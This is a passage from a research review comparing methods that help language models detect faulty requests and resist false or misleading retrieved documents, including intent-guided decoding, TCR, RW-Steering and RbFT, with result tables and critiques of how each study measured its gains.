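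### Handling errors without being told to

DEDUCE prompts the model to look for errors. In *Mis-prompt*, Zeng, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested how models handle errors without such a prompt, which they call proactive error handling. They gave faulty requests, with no further instructions, to 13 models from 2024. The faults were factual errors, faulty logic, missing information and mistakes in spelling, grammar or punctuation. They also gave the models an equal number of sound questions from TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark.

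GPT-4o judged separately whether each reply detected a fault and whether it corrected the fault accurately. Both scores are F1 scores, so they also fall when a model flags sound questions. The models averaged 47.0 for detection and 22.6 for accurate correction. On factual errors, GPT-4o scored 73.0 for detection and 41.6 for correction. On language mistakes, it scored only 6.5 for detection but 13.3 for correction, perhaps because it sometimes used the right spelling without pointing out the wrong one.

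The table shows what several remedies did for Qwen-2.5-32B.

| Method | Detection, F1 | Accurate correction, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1 | 27.2 |
| Three worked examples | 73.0 | 48.1 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 72.9 | 58.2 |
| Fine-tuning on faulty requests | 97.9 | 70.9 |

Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning led to almost the same detection score, but step-by-step reasoning scored ten points higher on correction. After fine-tuning, detection was nearly perfect, but the correction score was still 27 points lower than the detection score.

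The share of detected errors that the model corrected can't be found by dividing F1 scores, but it can be estimated by assuming that the model never objected to a sound question. Its recall R then follows from its F1 score F as R = F/(2 − F). On that assumption, fine-tuning raised detection from 34% to 96% of the faulty requests and correction from 16% to 55%, so the share of detected errors that were corrected grew only from 46% to 57%.

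The detection score of 97.9 may also overstate what the model learned. GPT-4o wrote the faulty requests, while the sound questions came from TriviaQA. A fine-tuned model could learn to recognise GPT-4o's style instead of the errors, just as a classifier can sort the SelfAware questions by their wording. A fairer test would use sound and faulty versions of the same request. Zeng and colleagues don't report how often the fine-tuned models objected to sound questions.

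### Weighing the document against memory, word by word

A model that has noticed a conflict still has to choose a source. In *When Context Misleads*, Jin, Yang and Chen (2026) warned models that the documents might be misleading and told them to put factual correctness first, but showed that these instructions weren't enough. The table shows Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy in per cent, with and without their method, intent-guided decoding.

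| Test set | Documents | No documents | Documents and warning | With intent-guided decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap | False | 91.5 | 42.0 | 77.0 |
| CounterFact | False | 92.8 | 36.0 | 89.4 |
| ConflictBank | False | 61.2 | 12.0 | 55.4 |
| KILT-NQ | True | 37.2 | 74.2 | 70.8 |
| TriviaQA | True | 65.6 | 90.2 | 85.6 |
| SQuAD | True | 31.2 | 94.2 | 87.8 |

On NQ-Swap, where another name replaces the correct answer in each passage, the false documents reduced the model's correct answers by more than half despite the warning.

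Intent-guided decoding changes the probabilities from which the model picks each next word, without retraining the model. It uses three versions of the prompt. The user version contains the full request and the documents. The context version contains the passage that best matches the question, with an instruction to follow it. The memory version contains no documents, and the method averages its results over three wordings to make them more stable.

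First, the method gets a short answer from the context version and another from the memory version. It gives the memory answer straight away if four conditions hold:

- the memory answer is valid and mostly the same across the three wordings;
- it differs from the context answer;
- the memory version considers it at least three times as likely as the context answer, after adjusting for length;
- the user version doesn't favour the context answer.

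If any condition fails, the model writes the answer one word (or part of a word) at a time with adjusted probabilities. For each candidate word v,

p_final(v) ∝ p_user(v) × (p_context(v) / p_memory(v))^λ

A positive λ raises the probability of the document's answer, and a negative λ raises the probability of the answer from memory. Suppose the user version gives "Glück" a probability of 0.7 and "Gurnah" 0.3, the context version gives 0.9 and 0.1, and the memory version gives 0.1 and 0.9. With λ = −0.5, the weight for "Glück" is 0.7 × 9^(−0.5) = 0.23 and the weight for "Gurnah" is 0.3 × (1/9)^(−0.5) = 0.90. Dividing each weight by their sum gives "Gurnah" a probability of 0.79.

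λ is zero when the context and memory versions predict nearly the same words, and it grows as they diverge. Its sign depends on the user's request and on which version is more confident. The method starts with 30% trust in the document if the user wants the truth, and 90% if the user wants to know what the document says. It shrinks λ if the favoured source looks unreliable, for example because the three memory wordings gave different answers.

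Across five open models and the three sets of false documents, the share of right answers rose from 25.8% to 58.3%, and the share that repeated the false answer fell from 57.9% to 22.5%. A few answers changed from the planted name to another wrong answer, as expected when the model's memory is unreliable. The method can also make a model follow the document more often. When the prompt told Qwen2.5-14B to follow the document, it gave the document's answer on NQ-Swap 81% of the time, up from 63%.

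Accuracy with true documents fell for every model when the prompt asked for the truth, by between 0.6 and 7.2 points depending on the test set. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common false documents are. Qwen2.5-14B gained an average of 43.9 points on the three false sets and lost 4.8 on the three true ones. If a share f of questions come with false documents, the method pays off when

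43.9f > 4.8(1 − f)

which means that f must be above about 10%. The same calculation gives about 5% for Qwen3-32B and 14% to 15% for Llama-3-8B and Phi-4. A search engine that returns mostly sound pages could easily fall below these thresholds, and the method would then lower overall accuracy. Simpler rules for choosing between two complete answers can cost much more. One that compares the model's confidence in each did almost as well on CounterFact (88.2%), but accuracy on SQuAD dropped to 49.2%.

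Intent-guided decoding doesn't tell the user about the conflict. With the altered press release, it changes the answer from "Louise Glück" to "Abdulrazak Gurnah", but neither answer comes with a warning. The method already measures how far the document and memory disagree, so a developer could use that number to trigger a warning, but Jin and colleagues report no test of detection. They also don't measure running time. Each word requires predictions from five prompts (one user, one context and three memory), which adds considerable computation.

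### Turning a conflict into a signal

In *Seeing through the Conflict*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to pass the result of detection to the model that writes the answer. Their method, transparent conflict resolution (TCR), describes each question and its document with three numbers. The first measures whether the two are about the same topic, the second whether they agree on the facts, and the third whether the model could answer from memory. Two separate text encoders produce the first two numbers. The researchers trained them on Wikidata facts, each paired with a paraphrase, a contradiction and an unrelated sentence. A small trained component converts the three numbers into extra input that the model receives before the text.

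On a test of 5,000 Wikidata facts, TCR detected conflicts with an F1 of 84.3, compared with 71.2 for prompting. It added 0.3% to the model's parameters and slowed Llama-3-8B from 28.3 to 26.7 tokens per second, so its overhead is far smaller than that of staged prompts.

It is unclear, however, how the method could work on a false document, because the second number compares the document with the question, not with the model's own answer. "Who won the 2021 Nobel Prize in Literature?" contains no name, so a document naming Gurnah and one naming Glück fit it equally well. The encoder could tell them apart only if it had stored information about who won.

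Ye and colleagues' results for final answers are hard to interpret. They report that TCR reduced the rate at which misleading documents override correct memories by 29.3 points. Their table marks this measure "lower is better", yet for Llama-3-8B it rises from 19.5 to 61.9 on one test set. The label may be the wrong way round, since they put the highest values in bold and elsewhere treat a drop as harmful. They don't give a formula that would settle this. The other main measure, recovery when the model's own knowledge is lacking, rose from 42.4 to 69.2. They don't report accuracy on true documents separately.

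Their formula for the effect of detection on the final error rate is useful whatever one makes of the results:

P(wrong) = (1 − ρ)[(1 − γ)ε + γβ] + ρ[(1 − α)β + αζ]

Here ρ is the share of questions with a bad document, α is the share of bad documents that the detector misses, and γ is the share of sound documents that it flags. The model answers wrongly with probability ε when the document is sound and unflagged, β when the document is flagged, whether sound or bad, and ζ when the document is bad and unflagged.

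With made-up values of ρ = 0.2, α = γ = ε = 0.1, β = 0.4 and ζ = 0.9, the model is wrong 19.4% of the time. Catching every bad document (α = 0) lowers this only to 18.4%, while halving the error rate after a flag (β = 0.2) lowers it to 14.2%. Better detection helps more if the detector misses 90% of bad documents (α = 0.9). The model is then wrong 27.4% of the time, and perfect detection lowers that to 18.4%, while halving β lowers it only to 25.4%.

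Ye and colleagues conclude that missing few conflicts is crucial if false alarms are rare and β is about equal to ε, meaning that a model is hardly more likely to be wrong after a flag than with a sound document. The second condition assumes away the problem of models that detect a false document but still answer wrongly. For a model such as Qwen-2.5-32B, which answered 13 of its 34 flagged RGB questions wrongly, β is much too high for the conclusion to hold.

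### Training the judgement and the answer together

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness*, found that training a model to recognise bad passages often fails to improve its answers, because the model labels a passage as bad and still lets it influence the answer. They gave small models questions with a mixture of relevant passages and inappropriate ones (false statements, fake news, hate speech or private data).

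Their starting point is a formula from research on animal learning, the Rescorla-Wagner model. In their adaptation, one more passage of a given kind increases that kind's influence V on the answer by roughly

ΔV = k(1 − V)

where k is a constant. The less influence a kind of passage has so far, the more the next one adds. With k = 0.2, the first bad passage raises V from 0 to 0.20, the second to 0.36 and the third to 0.49. A filter that lets through one bad passage out of ten therefore removes much less than nine tenths of the harm.

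RW-Steering fine-tunes the model to write its judgement of each passage and then its answer as one continuous text. Additional training examples contain at most three bad passages, in varying positions, to prepare the model for bad passages it fails to recognise. The table shows response quality for a small Qwen2 model as the share of bad passages grows. In filtering, the model labels the passages and a program deletes those labelled bad.

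| Method | 0% bad | 5% bad | 50% bad | 95% bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1 | 61.9 | 55.2 | 47.8 |
| Filtering | 74.9 | 72.7 | 61.2 | 55.5 |
| RW-Steering | 77.6 | 76.4 | 75.5 | 76.2 |

RW-Steering didn't lower response quality when all the passages were good. Response quality is the average of two GPT-4o ratings, one for how closely the answer matches a reference and one for how free it is of material from the bad passages, so it isn't a direct measure of accuracy. On the fake-news questions, the untrained Qwen2 scored 57 with the passages and 65 without any, because an answer written without passages can't copy from them. Part of RW-Steering's gain could therefore come from relying less on the passages in general.

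The evidence for joint training over separate training is also modest. When the share of bad passages was the same in training and testing, ordinary training on good answers scored 77.2 on the fake-news questions, training on detection first scored 75.3, and RW-Steering scored 77.5. RW-Steering's advantage over ordinary training appeared only when the share of bad passages varied. Wang, Liu and colleagues don't report how accurately the final model labels passages, so it's unclear from the study how often a correct label led to a correct answer.

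### Training on false documents

In *RbFT* (short for robust fine-tuning), Tu, Su and colleagues (2025) trained models on two tasks, using 20,000 questions from three standard question sets. In the first, the model labels each of five documents as helpful, related but unhelpful, irrelevant, or factually wrong. In the second, it has to answer correctly even though some or all of the documents are defective.

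A small Llama model created the false documents. It first invented a misleading answer of the same type as the right one, such as another city, and then rewrote the documents so that everything about the right answer referred to the false one. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the right one, averaged over the three question sets.

| Documents | Llama-3.2-3B, before | Llama-3.2-3B, after | Qwen2.5-3B, before | Qwen2.5-3B, after |
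|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5 | – | 20.8 | – |
| As retrieved | 43.8 | 48.4 | 41.8 | 45.4 |
| Each replaced by a false one with 40% probability | 32.8 | 44.2 | 30.4 | 40.4 |
| All false | 9.0 | 33.8 | 8.9 | 25.1 |

Accuracy with ordinary documents rose, so in this case resisting false documents didn't make the model worse at using true ones. The trained model takes about as long to answer as it did before (0.196 seconds per question for Llama, compared with 0.193). Astute RAG, a method that reconciles memory and documents through several prompts, takes 3.4 seconds.

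The trained Llama answered more questions correctly with only false documents than the untrained one did with no documents. Tu and colleagues suggest that even a false document can help the model recall the answer. In one example, the models had to name the Canadian city where the group that took over the tableware maker Roden Brothers had its headquarters. The documents mention Toronto, but they also name the buyer, Henry Birks and Sons, so a model that remembers where Birks was based could work out the answer. The untrained model answered "Toronto", and the trained one correctly answered "Montreal".

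Less encouraging explanations for the gain are also possible. The training and test questions came from the same sets, so the model may have learned the expected form of answer, which matters when only an exact match counts. It may also have learned to spot traces left by the automatic rewriting. Testing the trained model without documents would show how much of the gain is unrelated to reading false documents better.

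Whether detection or correction training works better depends on the documents Llama is given. With only false documents, it scored 22.7% after learning to label documents (together with ordinary question answering on sound ones), 30.3% after learning to answer despite false documents, and 33.8% after learning both. The model trained only on detection had not practised answering when every document was false. With ordinary documents, Llama scored highest with detection training alone, at 49.7%, compared with 42.7% for correction alone and 48.4% for both.

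The study doesn't report how accurately the models labelled documents. Its answering prompt tells the model to output only the answer, so, as with intent-guided decoding, users get no warning about the document.

### Stronger models

None of these studies tested its method on a frontier model from 2026. RW-Steering and RbFT were tested only on models with about one to three billion parameters, TCR on models of up to 13 billion, and intent-guided decoding on models of up to 32 billion. Zeng and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 but fine-tuned only open models. Newer models still have the problem, since the five that Luo and colleagues tested in 2026 mostly chose the false answer that an article argued for.

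Only DEDUCE gives any indication of how the gains change with stronger models. Wang, Sun and colleagues also tested it on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, both from 2024. The last column gives the average output length.

| Model and method | FalseQA accuracy | MisFactQA accuracy | Tokens per answer, MisFactQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, plain | 65.2% | 65.1% | 27.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini, worked examples | 74.6% | 70.1% | 34.2 |
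| GPT-4o-mini, DEDUCE | 83.9% | 82.9% | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, plain | 69.5% | 69.9% | 24.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3, worked examples | 79.1% | 83.8% | 154.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, DEDUCE | 87.6% | 84.6% | 100.8 |

These token counts are for the fine-tuned version, and the staged prompts would use many more. On MisFactQA, DEDUCE added 15 points for DeepSeek-V3 and 40 for Llama-3.1-8B, which started much lower. Worked examples alone added 14 points for DeepSeek-V3, though its answers were 50% longer. On FalseQA, DEDUCE beat the worked examples by more than eight points.

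Staged prompts and worked examples need only ordinary access to a model, so anyone could try them on the newest models. Intent-guided decoding has to change the model's token probabilities as it writes, and TCR has to insert trained values into the model's input. Outside researchers can do both with open-weight models, but for closed models, the companies that run them would generally have to do it.
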